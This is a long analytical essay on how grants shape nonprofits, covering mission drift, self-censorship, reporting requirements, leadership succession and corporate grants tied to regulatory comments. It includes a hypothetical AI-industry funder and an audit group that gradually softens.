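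*Drifting effectively* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2019) describes how the management scholars Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao study mission drift. They examine when audiences perceive an organization's actions as inconsistent with its mission, and how the organization can respond with "mission work" that presents the changes as natural extensions. When Google moved from search into robotics and biotech, for instance, audiences saw the moves as deliberate additions to its existing identity. This approach makes sense for studying reputations but is less suitable for studying a funder's influence, because a grantee that is good at mission work could drift a long way without anyone noticing.

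### Three test cases

Suppose a charity that teaches adults to read adds computing classes because a funder will pay $100,000 a year for them. That alone is not mission drift, since most programmes exist because somebody pays for them. It matters more whether the classes serve the charity's purpose well enough to justify what they take from its other work. They might, if the students need to read on screens to find jobs. But suppose the grant covers only the teachers, and the charity moves $20,000 from its reading classes to pay for the extra rent and management. This is realistic, since Khieng and Dahles found that some Cambodian nonprofits got nothing from donors for administration, and others as little as 5 to 7 percent of total costs. If the computing classes do little for literacy, the charity has drifted, even though its budget has grown and its reading classes continue.

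A second charity trucks drinking water to a village and stops once the village has a working well. Its purpose was to get safe water to people, so stopping is adaptation, even if a funder suggested it. The hard part is deciding whether the need has gone. If villagers still queue at the truck, and only a funder who would rather pay for something else thinks the well is adequate, the charity should not rely on the funder's judgment.

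In the third case, a consumer group keeps its mission statement, its staff and its annual report on the privacy practices of technology companies, but it stops criticizing one company. The group has not drifted if the company has fixed its practices. A sensible test is to look at how the group treats similar conduct by other companies. If it still condemns them for collecting children's data but ignores this company for doing the same, it is making an exception that nothing in its purpose justifies. A single omission proves little, because the group may have been short of staff that year or thought that others had covered the story, but several years of omissions would be harder to explain.

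An AI funder would probably benefit most from drift like the consumer group's. A group that audits AI systems could keep auditing most of them thoroughly but never get around to auditing the funder's.

### How researchers measure drift

The easiest way to look for mission drift is to compare the wording of mission statements over time. Berlan did this for 152 internationally active American nonprofits over 14 years, using the short description of purpose in each one's annual tax form. He counted 266 changes, of which 131 altered the range of activities the description allowed. The other 135 changed only the language.

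Even the real changes may have happened before they appeared on the forms. Berlan found a jump in changes to the description in 2008, the year the US tax agency introduced a new form that displayed it more prominently. Other kinds of change did not jump that year, and the jump did not continue into 2009 and 2010, as it might have if the recession had caused it. He concludes that many nonprofits were probably paying more attention to the description and correcting old text.

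Comparing the wording of mission statements also misses changes that nobody writes down. Berlan opens with Water For People, a Denver nonprofit that created a new post to lead its programmes. Within a year it had moved from scattered one-time projects to a long-term presence in particular communities, without changing its mission statement. Some organizations have no statement to compare. In *The Nonprofit Crisis* (Berman, 2025), the former head of the Center for Justice Innovation, one of America's largest criminal justice nonprofits, recalls that it had none for years.

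Researchers can instead track which programmes an organization runs and how much it spends on each. This comes closer to operative goals, but programme names can mislead. The Scottish performing arts charity rebranded existing services because funders wanted something new, so a list of its programmes would show more change than there was. An organization can also keep an old name for work that has become quite different. Spending figures would not reveal that the consumer group spared one company, because it would spend the same amount on the report either way.

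Interviews can reveal why an organization changed, if people are willing to admit it. Koch and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Kelly in which nearly a quarter of survey respondents said they had altered priorities or goals to get a particular contribution. The true share may well be higher, since this is embarrassing to admit. Some people also may not notice their own organization's drift. Henderson and Lambert found that the charities they studied did not regularly consider the risk.

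Front-line staff and beneficiaries may notice a decline in a service before the board does. But beneficiaries can judge only the help they get, and may be happy with a programme unrelated to the charity's purpose. People the charity no longer serves are unlikely to fill in its surveys. The most convincing approach is to combine several kinds of evidence, as Henderson and Lambert did with interviews, accounts, grant applications and reports to funders. This takes a lot of work, which is one reason they studied only four charities.

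### What charities do when funders push

In 2011 Tremblay-Boire surveyed 52 Canadian charities, picked at random from the tax agency's directory after she excluded churches and similar religious bodies. Fifteen said at least one funder had tried to impose a new activity or change an existing one. Only three complied, and one of those later went back to its original structure. Others negotiated a compromise or refused.

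Three out of fifteen is a low rate, though she notes that some charities may have given in without telling her. It could still be enough for a funder that can keep those three and drop the rest. The funders in her study also made their requests openly, so the charities knew what they were refusing.

Competition for money seemed to make it harder for charities to balance funding with their mission. Of the 22 charities that found funding harder to get than five years earlier, 14 said they had difficulty with this balance at least sometimes, compared with 7 of the other 22 that answered. But the same person at each charity answered both questions, and someone who is gloomy about funding may be gloomy about the mission too.

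Henderson and Lambert's four charities all support people with disabilities, illnesses or other additional needs. The researchers also interviewed staff at ten funders. They gave the charities the names of compass points:

| Charity | Main work | Grants as share of income | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Supports families of disabled children | 82% | Kept its mission |
| South | Runs play centres for children with additional needs | 68% | Drifted |
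| East | Brings performing arts to hospitals and hospices | More than half | Kept its mission |
| West | Runs activities for disabled people and lobbies for them | 11% | Kept its mission |

South drifted, although North relied more heavily on grants. South wanted to grow, it set income targets for its fundraisers, and its services were easy to adapt to what funders liked. One bank wanted to support 1,000 children from special schools, and South's chief executive said that 600 would have had a better experience. That looks like goal displacement, in which reaching the number became the goal. South also opened its weekend sessions to children without disabilities, which went beyond its stated mission. This is the clearest evidence of drift, though mixed sessions might also be good for the disabled children. South's chairman said that funders had influenced where it expanded but would not influence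 its essence or culture.

North changed too, but less. Its biggest funder then, the Big Lottery Fund, required reports on results. North could not produce them, so it built a system to collect the data. Its staff became more professional and referred clients to other services instead of doing odd jobs for them, such as taking out the rubbish. North then used its data to find families whom no grant covered and to seek money for them. It had an advantage because its funders also depended on it, in Emerson's terms: they could see its specialized work only through its reports, and some badly wanted to reach the poor areas where it worked.

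West could be choosy because most of its income came from invested legacies. It took no government money, since part of its mission was to lobby the government for better services.

The study can't establish how common drift is, because it covers only four cases and the researchers themselves judged what counted as drift. But it does show that a charity can get four-fifths of its income from grants and keep its mission.

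Cambodian nonprofits have fewer alternatives. Khieng and Dahles surveyed 312 of them in 2011 and 2012 and interviewed leaders of 43. Grants and donations, mostly from abroad, made up about 75 percent of their budgets. One organization that promoted health through broadcasting could not find enough money for health, so it moved into community work outside the media and wrote proposals on good governance. Its representative said it did only what donors wanted. Other leaders refused to change their work to suit donors. One health nonprofit's director used surveys and evaluations to persuade donors that his approach would get the results they wanted, and some directors turned money down.

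Khieng and Dahles rated the effect of grants and donations on nonprofits' goals as moderate, and that of government funding as strong. They based the ratings on their own reading of the interviews and acknowledge that the ratings may be subjective. The strong rating rests on a few organizations that seem to exist only to win government contracts. These have no permanent staff and go dormant between contracts, and one director said that about 40 percent of the budget was left over, mostly for members to share. Calling this drift is odd, because these organizations apparently never had another mission. An organization founded to suit a funder can serve that funder from the start without drifting.

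### What the larger studies found

The few large quantitative studies mostly find that organizations do not change their missions to suit their funding. *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory* (Bullock, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, is the largest and most recent one covered here. Bullock analyzed 8,359 tax returns from 961 American charities between 2010 and 2021. She expected charities with government funding or commercial income to drift more, but found no evidence that they did.

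Berlan's results are similar for missions but not for programmes. Nonprofits with more government funding were no more likely to change how they described their mission, but they were more likely to start a new programme, or make a different programme their largest, without changing the mission. This fits the interviews, in which funders were more successful at changing what charities did than how charities described their purpose. But governments may prefer to fund organizations that are already starting new programmes. Government money averaged only 9 percent of income, so few of these nonprofits can have depended on it heavily.

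Koch and colleagues followed 155 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul and coded their mission statements in 1980, 1984, 1988 and 1992 by the activities and beneficiaries mentioned. They also asked managers what their organizations actually did, and the answers generally matched the statements. Neither reliance on donations nor the share of government funding predicted later changes in mission, and the researchers conclude that "mission did not follow money". But they looked only every four years and left out organizations that closed, including any that closed after losing their funding. Their categories were also broad, so a group that stopped criticizing hospitals and began to praise them would still count as a health organization.

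Together, these studies give good reason to doubt that government money routinely changes nonprofits' missions. They are much weaker evidence about recurring grants from a single funder, because none of them measured what share of a nonprofit's budget came from one source that could refuse to renew its funding. Berlan came closest by measuring the share of income from the largest category of funding, but a category such as public donations can include thousands of separate donors.

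Koch and colleagues found that the missions of the other nonprofits in an organization's network did predict changes in its own mission. The network consisted of nonprofits with which it exchanged information, staff or clients, or whose managers its own manager knew. If many of its partners served the elderly, for example, it was more likely to include the elderly in its own mission four years later. Similar organizations also tend to seek each other out, so the partners may not have caused all of these changes. But a funder that brings its grantees together, as the Gates Foundation does through meetings in its AI programme, could influence their missions this way even if its money alone would not.

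## How grantees adjust without being told to

A funder can change a grantee without asking for anything. Staff can guess what the funder would like, and over time they may come to share its outlook. Grant paperwork can also redirect their attention, and the money can change who runs the organization. The funder may not even know that any of this is happening.

### Guessing what the funder wants

Anticipatory compliance means doing what one expects a funder to want without being asked. Someone drafting a grantee's plan for next year might consider how the funder would react to each item when deciding whether to renew the grant, and leave out one that could annoy it. The funder never sees that item, so it has nothing to object to, and the plan looks to outsiders like the grantee's free choice.

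In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general pattern the "rule of anticipated reactions". In one of his examples, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought the public had more influence than this suggested, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to one move or another. They rarely had to reverse a policy, since they had already ruled out the ones that would cause trouble.

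Friedrich's rule also suggests a way to detect hidden influence. If we can trace even one reversal to a particular person or group, they probably influence many other decisions that nobody had to reverse. For example, a grantee might have withdrawn a report after its funder complained. The method works badly on a funder that never complains, because there are no reversals to find. The closest substitute might be a grant that the funder declined to renew, since other grantees may have inferred from it what the funder dislikes.

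Stronger evidence would come from cases in which organizations' beliefs about a funder change even though it has asked them for nothing new. If anticipatory compliance occurs, their behavior should change too, and those with the most money at stake should change the most.

Something like this happened in the United States in 2025, when President Trump ordered his administration to root out "illegal" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) efforts. What counted as illegal was unclear, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The DEI Dilemma* (2025) calls the orders "strategically ambiguous". The news organization ProPublica compared the mission statements in charities' tax filings with those from the year before, and found that more than 1,000 charities had removed or toned down language about race, inequity or disadvantaged groups. UNICEF USA, for example, had promised to pursue a more equitable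 world for every child, and now promised a better one. The orders to federal agencies did not require charities to rewrite their mission statements, so most of these edits look like guesses about what might attract attention.

It is less clear that the charities were guessing in order to protect their funding. About half of those that made such edits reported no government funding. Money may still have had an effect, because ProPublica does not say how common government funding was among charities that left their statements alone. If only a third of those had it, then charities with government funding were more likely to make the edits. But many charities evidently had other fears, such as an investigation. Some foundations seem to have had them too. NEMO's *Study shows widespread self-censorship in philanthropy in the US* reports that the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy checked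 nearly 800 foundation websites against archived copies and found that 8.3 percent had removed or reworded DEI language. Most of these foundations had little reason to fear losing a grant, because foundations give grants and generally don't depend on receiving them.

Changing its language to match what it guesses a funder wants does not always protect a grantee. The Center for Workforce Inclusion, which helps older people find jobs, removed a commitment to "especially" help low-income and disadvantaged adults from its website, and later renamed itself CWI Works. The White House still called the group "leftist" and "DEI-promoting" when it proposed sweeping cuts to a programme that was a critical source of the group's funding. BrightSpark, a child care nonprofit near Seattle, instead kept the word "anti-racist" in its mission statement, although more than a quarter of its revenue came from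 federal grants.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025) reports a survey in which 63 percent of nonprofit communications staff feared government retaliation or a loss of funding for their advocacy. It was a short online survey of 340 people, little more than half of whom worked at nonprofits. People who are afraid may also still speak up.

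Foreign policy think tanks are a closer parallel to grantees that guess what a particular funder wants. *No such thing as a free donation?* examined 45 of the world's top think tanks and found that effectively all of them took money from companies or governments with a stake in nuclear weapons. The researchers interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one analyst answered "all the time".

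A grant manager at a defence contractor had little interest in grantees' research but hoped they would hesitate before contradicting the company's interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that recipients know they might not get money next time if they are "very disloyal". Neither manager described giving grantees instructions.

This evidence comes only from interviews, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample. They found some interviewees through others, and analysts who are unhappy with their field may be more eager to talk about it. The grant managers' candid remarks are harder to dismiss because they do not flatter their employers. One analyst said it was somewhat reassuring that the think tank's main funder could not easily withdraw its money. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's view that a funder's power depends on its discretion over the money.

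### Coming to agree with the funder

Avoiding a subject you care about is unpleasant, and one way to end the discomfort is to stop caring about it. Emerson called this "cost reduction", a change in values that makes it less painful to meet a powerful party's demands.

His example is an old-fashioned courtship. A young woman with strict morals badly wants to date, but the man who occasionally takes her out also sees other women, and he makes sexual advances. She could loosen her morals and rationalize the change, or she could lose interest in dating and pursue a career. Either would relieve the tension, but a career would also reduce the man's power, because she would need him less. If she changes her morals, she avoids the pain of one demand but is still vulnerable to the next.

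A grantee can become less dependent on a funder by finding other money or managing with less, but it is usually easier to change its own views so that compliance is less uncomfortable. An analyst who cuts a chapter criticizing the funder may tell herself that the report was too long. A year later she may decide that the topic was never the institute's strength, and after five years she may think the criticism was unfair. New colleagues then learn this as the institute's view, without anyone censoring them.

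Emerson expected cost reduction even between parties with equal power, and he thought it generally deepened and stabilized their relationship. Cost reduction is therefore hard to distinguish from the ordinary way people who work together come to think alike. Some of that convergence is learning. The analyst may have been wrong about the chapter, and the funder's view may be better.

To find out whether dependence on grants changes what staff value, researchers would have to distinguish staff whose views have changed from staff who act against their own views. They could ask people for their opinions in confidence before the first grant and again some years later. They could also check whether staff return to their old positions when the money ends. Those who had only been trying to please the funder should do so, unlike those whose values had changed.

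There is not much evidence of either kind, but the history of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, comes fairly close. *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) draws on the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and the archives of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. According to the study, lynching and mob violence topped the NAACP's agenda in its early decades. Then the fund tied the largest donation the NAACP had ever received to work on education. The organization turned to fighting segregated schools, which remained its dominant focus for the rest of the century, long after the grant.

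A change in the organization's values could explain this, but there are other explanations. The education campaign won a famous victory in the Supreme Court, which is a good reason to continue it. The Garland Fund also said openly what it wanted, so the change began with pressure rather than silent adjustment.

The other evidence is mostly opinion and personal experience. A commentary in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for example, argues that templates and scoring rubrics teach grantees which phrases are acceptable, and that grantees internalize this language because their funding depends on it. This is plausible, but an organization can adopt a funder's vocabulary without adopting its views. Cost reduction has the weakest evidence of the four processes. It could still be the most useful to a funder that wants allies, because staff who sincerely agree with the funder have no reason to hide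 their support or withdraw it.

### What the forms ask for

Application forms and progress reports can change what a grantee works on, even if its staff never think about the funder's opinions. Staff spend more time on work that gives them good answers to the questions on the forms, which leaves less time for everything else. This can happen even if the funder only wanted figures it could compare.

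Turpin and Shier (2026), in *Understanding Government-Nonprofit Funding Agreements in Human Service Organizations Using Resource Dependence Theory*, interviewed 32 leaders of Canadian nonprofits that provide services such as housing support and food banks. All of the nonprofits got some money from government. One leader had noticed a huge gap in services for a very vulnerable group, but the government funder rejected the application because nobody had studied the group, so no research showed the need. The evidence rule is reasonable, and probably no official wanted these people to go without help. But a nonprofit that learns from such a rejection may propose a project for a well-studied group next time.

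Rules about grant size have similar effects. One leader saw a funder turn away a very small agency with a good project because it asked for $25,000 and the minimum was $30,000. The obvious response is to think of another $5,000 worth of work. Applying also takes staff away from other work. Another leader's staff spent 30 hours on an application, when they could have supported 30 families in that time.

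Once a grant begins, the reporting requirements matter more. One nonprofit leader complained that the work had become about hitting metrics by getting clients in and out quickly, and said this was not working. Funders often wanted elaborate evaluations without paying for them, so nonprofits had to find the staff and money elsewhere. Some funders also wanted clients' personal stories, and one leader said that failing to supply them could lead to less funding and fewer staff.

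Most of these leaders changed their organizations to fit the grants, and few challenged the funder. When a senior official told one of those few that the nonprofit did not fit into any of the government's boxes, the leader replied that the government should find a new box.

*NGOs, Foreign Donors, and Organizational Processes* (Rauh, 2010) describes an Indonesian nonprofit that began as a small bank for poor women. Donor money made it grow rapidly, and in less than three years it had switched to programmes on good governance. It opened offices, equipped them with computers and held formal events with government officials, while its staff had less and less contact with the community. Its donors considered it a great success. The account comes from one of its founders, who was unhappy with the result.

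The best way to measure the effect of forms would be to give some randomly chosen grantees a different report to fill in. If forms matter, these grantees should gradually shift their effort toward whatever is counted in the new report. Turpin and Shier's evidence comes only from interviews with leaders who volunteered. The researchers agreed not to collect information that would identify the leaders' organizations, so outsiders cannot check what changed. Their evidence is consistent with Berlan's finding that nonprofits with more government funding were more likely to start new programmes without changing their missions.

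An AI funder might ask all applicants on its application form how they cooperate with AI developers. The question is innocent, but a group that mostly criticizes developers would have little to write, and it might start a cooperative project just to have an answer.

### Who brings in the money, and who takes over

Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders control organizations mainly through changes of leadership, which they called "executive succession" in a passage that Nienhüser quotes. On their account, the people who can win grants for a nonprofit that is short of money use their power inside it to influence who gets the top jobs, and they favor candidates who will preserve that power. People also tend to prefer others with backgrounds like their own, so lawyers promote lawyers. The new leaders then make the decisions, so the funder can influence both the appointments and the decisions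 without taking part in hiring.

If this is right, an organization whose main source of money changes should appoint leaders with different backgrounds, and its policies should change after they arrive. Some of the evidence comes from records rather than interviews, but most of it concerns companies. Nienhüser describes a 1987 study by Fligstein of 100 of the largest American companies between 1919 and 1979. Over that period, more and more of their presidents came from the finance department. Fligstein found that companies were more likely to promote people who had the knowledge their strategies and structures required.

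Boeker studied 67 companies over 22 years. Poor performance made companies more likely to dismiss their senior managers, but powerful managers were better able to keep their jobs. They were safer when the chief executive had personally recruited more of the management team. If nonprofits are similar, a director who hires several like-minded colleagues may be hard to remove even after the reason for hiring them is gone.

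Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that individual leaders account for little of what organizations do, which is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on succession. In studies they cited, a change of manager or mayor made only a marginal difference. Both claims may be true because the environment selects the leaders. A nonprofit that needs grants may replace one good fundraiser with another, and little will change. Succession would then matter most when the main source of money changes and a different kind of person takes charge. They also thought that some dismissals are largely symbolic, reassuring outsiders but changing little in practice.

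None of these companies lived on grants, so research on social movements may be more relevant. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, summarizes Staggenborg's study of American pro-choice organizations. The founders were different people from the professionals who later maintained the organizations and made careers in the movement. The professionals introduced formal membership lists and voting rules, which helped the organizations survive hard times. Organizations with professional staff also shifted toward more conventional tactics and worked more easily in coalitions. A funder could get a tamer organization just by paying for salaries, although the members might well think the stability was worth it.

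Jenkins and Eckert (1986) asked whether money from elites had tamed the civil rights movement. As *Organizational Issues* explains, they combined newspaper reports of protests with data on funding. The money followed the protests, so funders did not create the movement. Funders mostly supported moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money "channeled" the movement's organizations in more moderate directions. But some funders deliberately supported militant groups, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda.

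This is mixed evidence that grants change organizations through their staff. Much of the effect could have come from funders choosing groups that were already moderate. Haines studied the funding of Black organizations from 1950 to 1970 and thought that radicals' militancy had increased funding for moderates. If so, the radicals influenced the funders at least as much as the reverse.

### Three renewals

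These processes can build on one another. Suppose a nonprofit called Benefit Watch investigates faulty software that government agencies use to decide who gets welfare benefits. It has three investigators and two testers, who check software for agencies before they buy it. It raises $900,000 a year from various sources, and an AI funder adds a grant of $300,000 a year for the testing, renewable every two years. The funder never comments on the investigations.

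On the first renewal form, Benefit Watch has to report how many agencies it has helped and how many products it has tested. An investigation takes a year and adds nothing to either number. When an investigator leaves, the founder, who is also the director, hires a tester instead. She also delays a report on one software company until after the funder's decision, as a precaution. The funder renews the grant and raises it to $450,000. The head of testing, whose figures made the application strong, becomes deputy director.

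The deputy director writes Benefit Watch's second grant application, so she also plans its next two years. She proposes more testing because she knows it well and thinks it helps people. Her new hires find that companies show more of their code when Benefit Watch isn't attacking them in the press. Several of the hires conclude that investigations do more harm than good. When another investigator leaves, she uses the salary to hire a tester. The grant rises to $600,000.

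Then the founder retires. The chief investigator applies for her job, but his work has made enemies, some of them potential donors. The deputy director brings in 40 percent of the budget, and the board has no reason strong enough to pass her over. As director, she notices that the investigations team has published only one report in two years. That is unsurprising for a team of one, but she has a budget to balance, and she closes the team before the third renewal.

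| Stage | Funder's share of budget | Investigators | Testers | Who planned the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 25% | 3 | 2 | Founder |
| First renewal | 33% | 2 | 4 | Founder |
| Second renewal | 40% | 1 | 6 | Head of testing, as deputy director |
| Third renewal | 40% | 0 | 7 | Head of testing, as director |

Now a legislature asks Benefit Watch about a law that would force developers to withdraw any AI model that fails an outside audit. Six years earlier, the answer would probably have come from someone who had spent months investigating a faulty product. The new director says that in her experience, cooperation with developers works better than bans. She sincerely believes this, and she may be right.

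Nobody in this story gave in to a threat, and the funder may never have had an opinion about investigations. The same processes could easily have pulled Benefit Watch toward investigations instead. If another funder had paid for the investigators, the founder would have had less reason to replace them. A scandal over welfare software might have brought in donations for investigations, and then the chief investigator would have been the obvious successor.

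### Grantees that only appear to comply

Many grantees are less passive than they have seemed so far. Rauh argues that nonprofits in poor countries respond strategically to foreign donors. She uses the management scholar Christine Oliver's 1991 list of responses, which runs from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation. One kind of avoidance is decoupling, in which an organization makes its paperwork match what outsiders expect while its daily work continues much as before. If grantees can do this, a funder may get reports it likes but very little change in their work.

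Some grantees do decouple what they write for donors from the work they do. Rauh draws on a large study by Wallace, Bornstein and Chapman of British aid organizations and the African nonprofits they fund. Staff wrote plans in the format donors required, put them aside while they did the work, and returned to them when a report was due. One nonprofit explained that setting targets below what you can achieve makes your performance look better and impresses funders. A director admitted that staff "cooked up assumptions" about people they had no time to meet.

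Some nonprofits bargain with their funders. In the same study, South African nonprofits were more likely than Ugandan ones to renegotiate terms or refuse money, and some turned donors down several times before getting an agreement they liked. In India, a group of nonprofits spent more than six months negotiating an agreement with the World Bank and won reporting procedures that both sides could accept.

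American charities that edited their mission statements in 2025 also described something like decoupling. The leader of the Galt Foundation, a staffing firm for people with disabilities, told ProPublica that it had removed references to diversity and inclusion from its tax filings but that its actual mission had not changed. A lawyer who advises nonprofits had suggested that organizations could remove DEI terms from public documents and reaffirm their commitment directly to supporters. These are the charities' own assurances, and confirming them would require examining their work closely.

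The objection is right about many grantees, but it applies least to the most dependent ones. Nonprofits can bargain if they have a good reputation or other sources of money, and a single funder has the least power over those nonprofits anyway. Refusing money also limits what a nonprofit can do. Rauh describes a Mexican labor rights group that takes grants only from a few like-minded donors. It has kept its autonomy, but it has too few staff and reaches its goals more slowly. Rauh thinks it highly unlikely that a dependent organization could control its funders for long.

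Foundations also limit what grantees can negotiate. Kohl-Arenas, who studied foundations and the California farm worker movement, told the Niskanen Center that nonprofit and foundation staff negotiate over how to approach social change. But the foundations would not support strikes, boycotts or unionization. A grantee could still influence a great deal about a project that needed none of these.

Decoupling also becomes harder to maintain over time. Someone has to remember which parts of the paperwork are only for show, and new staff or the funder may take the official plan seriously. Pfeffer and Salancik warned that organizations that comply invite further demands, because outsiders see that their influence has worked. An organization that only pretends to comply looks much the same from outside, so it would probably invite further demands too. Decoupling also doesn't prevent a change of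 leadership like the one at Benefit Watch, where the board was not pretending when it chose the candidate who could raise money.

How well decoupling protects a grantee depends most on what the grantee produces. A food bank can describe its work in whatever words a funder prefers and still hand out the same food. But a policy institute's main product is what it writes, so if its analysts privately support a law but publish nothing in its favor, a funder that opposes the law already has most of what it could want from them.

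## Do grants change what organizations say in public?

Much of what grantees tell legislators and regulators is on public record, so researchers can compare it with the funder's position and with the dates of the grants. Agreement with the funder is weak evidence by itself that a grant changed what the grantee says. A taxpayers' group funded by a brewery may oppose a tax on beer, for example, but it may have opposed such taxes for decades.

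The influence effect is the part of the agreement between grantees and their funder that arises because the grants changed the grantees, while the selection effect is the part that arises because the funder chose or kept grantees who already agreed. A funder can benefit from either, but only the influence effect means that grants change what organizations say.

### Company grants and federal rules

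*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to separate the two effects. It studies public comments on the rules that US federal agencies propose. An agency that wants a new rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments for a month or two, and consider them before deciding. It then publishes the final rule with a discussion of the arguments for and against it. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored the comments, so officials have a reason to read them.

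The researchers began with 1,397 large American companies and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. They took the foundations' grants from tax forms and matched them to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. About 11,000 nonprofits had received a grant from one of the foundations and commented on at least one rule. Each combination of a company, a nonprofit and a year counts as one observation, for a total of about 122 million, most of them for companies and nonprofits that had no connection to each other.

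In a typical year, the companies gave about $250 million to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what they spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of the money probably had nothing to do with rules, since the total includes every grant to a university or hospital that ever commented on the same rule as its donor. But the total also leaves out gifts that companies or their executives make directly, which the tax forms do not cover, and a company that wanted to hide a gift might well make it that way.

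A company has good reason to want nonprofits on its side, because officials expect it to argue for its own profits. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* describes a study by Geoff Lorenz of 4,700 bills in the US Congress. The variety of interests behind a bill was the best predictor of whether a committee would consider it. The number of supporters and the amount they spent on lobbying mattered less.

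### Comparing each pair with itself

Suppose a drug company and a diabetes charity comment on the same rules in most years because both care about insulin, and the company also gives the charity money in most years. The data would show a link between grants and commenting on the same rules, even if the money had no effect on the charity's comments.

Fixed effects are a statistical way to remove such lasting differences. A fixed effect for each pair lets the researchers check whether a company and a charity comment on the same rule more often around the time of a grant than they usually do. A fixed effect for each year removes anything that affected everyone at once, such as the wave of new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

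On average, a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in 0.175 percent of observations. Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much higher the chance was if the company had given the nonprofit a grant in the same year or the year before:

| What the comparison removes | Increase, in percentage points | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between years | 1.167 | 667% |
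| Also the usual habits of each company and each nonprofit | 0.727 | 415% |
| Differences between years and the usual habits of each pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| Also anything particular to the company or the nonprofit in that year | 0.080 | 46% |

Comparing each pair with itself removes almost nine-tenths of the raw gap. So most of the link between grants and shared comments comes from which nonprofits the companies fund, and it looks much more like selection than influence. But the increase that remains is large, at 76 percent. It is still 46 percent in the strictest comparison, which also accounts for a company giving more and commenting more in the same year, perhaps because it has just hired a bigger public affairs team.

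In the strictest comparison, the researchers found no link between whether a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rules and grants made the year after. If a growing interest in some topic led a company both to fund a nonprofit and to comment on the same rules, we would expect extra grants just after the comments as well as just before. The result is also some evidence against the idea that companies commonly reward nonprofits for helpful comments.

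The method can't measure the effect of a grant that a company gives a nonprofit every year, because there is no year without a grant to compare with and the pair's fixed effect absorbs whatever the money has done. It also partly misses the effect of a single grant that changes a nonprofit for good, since the nonprofit will still appear to agree with the company in later years without a grant. The 76 percent therefore mostly measures what happens when grants start and stop, and could miss a slow change like the one at Benefit Watch.

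### What the comments said

A nonprofit can comment on the same rule as a donor without agreeing with the donor, so the researchers used software to score how similar the wording of two comments was, giving more weight to rare words. A company's and a nonprofit's comments were more similar by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation when the company had recently given the nonprofit a grant. When the researchers compared the same pair with and without a recent grant, the difference was 6.1 percent of a standard deviation.

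These changes are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 6.1 percent of a standard deviation would move a pair from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The estimate from comparing pairs with themselves is also only weakly significant, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one about twice as large as the estimate.

Two comments can use the same words and reach opposite conclusions, so the researchers also measured how negative each comment was. They found no sign that grants went to nonprofits whose comments clashed in tone with the company's, or that the tone of the comments moved closer together after a grant. The measure is crude, because it counts negative words from a list made for financial documents. Still, if grants often turned opponents of a company into supporters, one might expect it to show some convergence in tone.

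Even a real increase in similarity would not show who persuaded whom. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works to improve access to housing and credit for communities of color. The next year, the bank and the institute both warned a banking regulator that a proposed rule on risky mortgages would keep people from buying homes. Greenlining's chief executive told Chicago Booth that funding had never influenced its advocacy. When a bank's comments resemble Greenlining's recommendations, she said, the institute takes it as a sign that its advocacy is working. Researchers can't rule out this explanation by comparing word counts, though Greenlining has an interest in giving it.

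Officials seem to pay more attention to a company when its grantees comment on the same rule. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's final discussion was more similar to the company's comment, by about 16 percent of a standard deviation. In these cases, agencies that usually name commenters also mentioned the company about a third more often. The results didn't change after accounting for the company's spending on lobbying that agency. But the company may have worked harder in other ways on the rules it cared about most, and those may be the same rules on which it wanted nonprofits to comment.

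### Comments for sale, or comments made affordable

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations of their results. One is that some nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. The other is that when a company expects a new rule, it finds nonprofits that already share its view and helps to pay their costs so that they have time to comment.

The increase in shared commenting fits both explanations. Once a grant lets a nonprofit hire a policy analyst, it will probably comment more, whatever it believes. The timing of the grants does not distinguish the explanations either, because a company that wanted to help a nonprofit afford to comment would also pay beforehand.

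The similarity of the comments is better evidence that some are for sale. If a grant only paid for a comment the nonprofit already wanted to write, it is not obvious why that comment should resemble the company's more than the nonprofit's other comments do. One possible reason is that companies give money when a rule comes up on which they and the nonprofit agree unusually closely. To test this, the researchers compared only comments to the same agency from the same kinds of companies and nonprofits. The increase in similarity shrank to 3.2 percent of a standard deviation and was again only weakly significant.

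The researchers doubt that companies could time their grants so precisely. But they point out that large companies employ specialists in Washington who watch the agencies daily and call on allies when a rule is coming. These specialists could probably manage it at least some of the time.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) concluded that companies use grants strategically "to induce" favorable comments. The published version calls the evidence circumstantial, which is fairer. The evidence gives good reason to think that grants lead nonprofits to comment more on their donors' concerns, but only weak reason to think that grants change what the nonprofits say.

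A grant that only helps an organization express a view it already holds can still mislead officials who do not know about the grant. Suppose ten nonprofits have looked at a proposed rule, and five support it while five oppose it. None can spare the staff to comment until a company gives money to the five opponents. The agency then receives five comments against the rule and none for it, although nobody has changed their mind. In 2010, an executive at the chemical company Monsanto wrote about a plan to fund outside advocates that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

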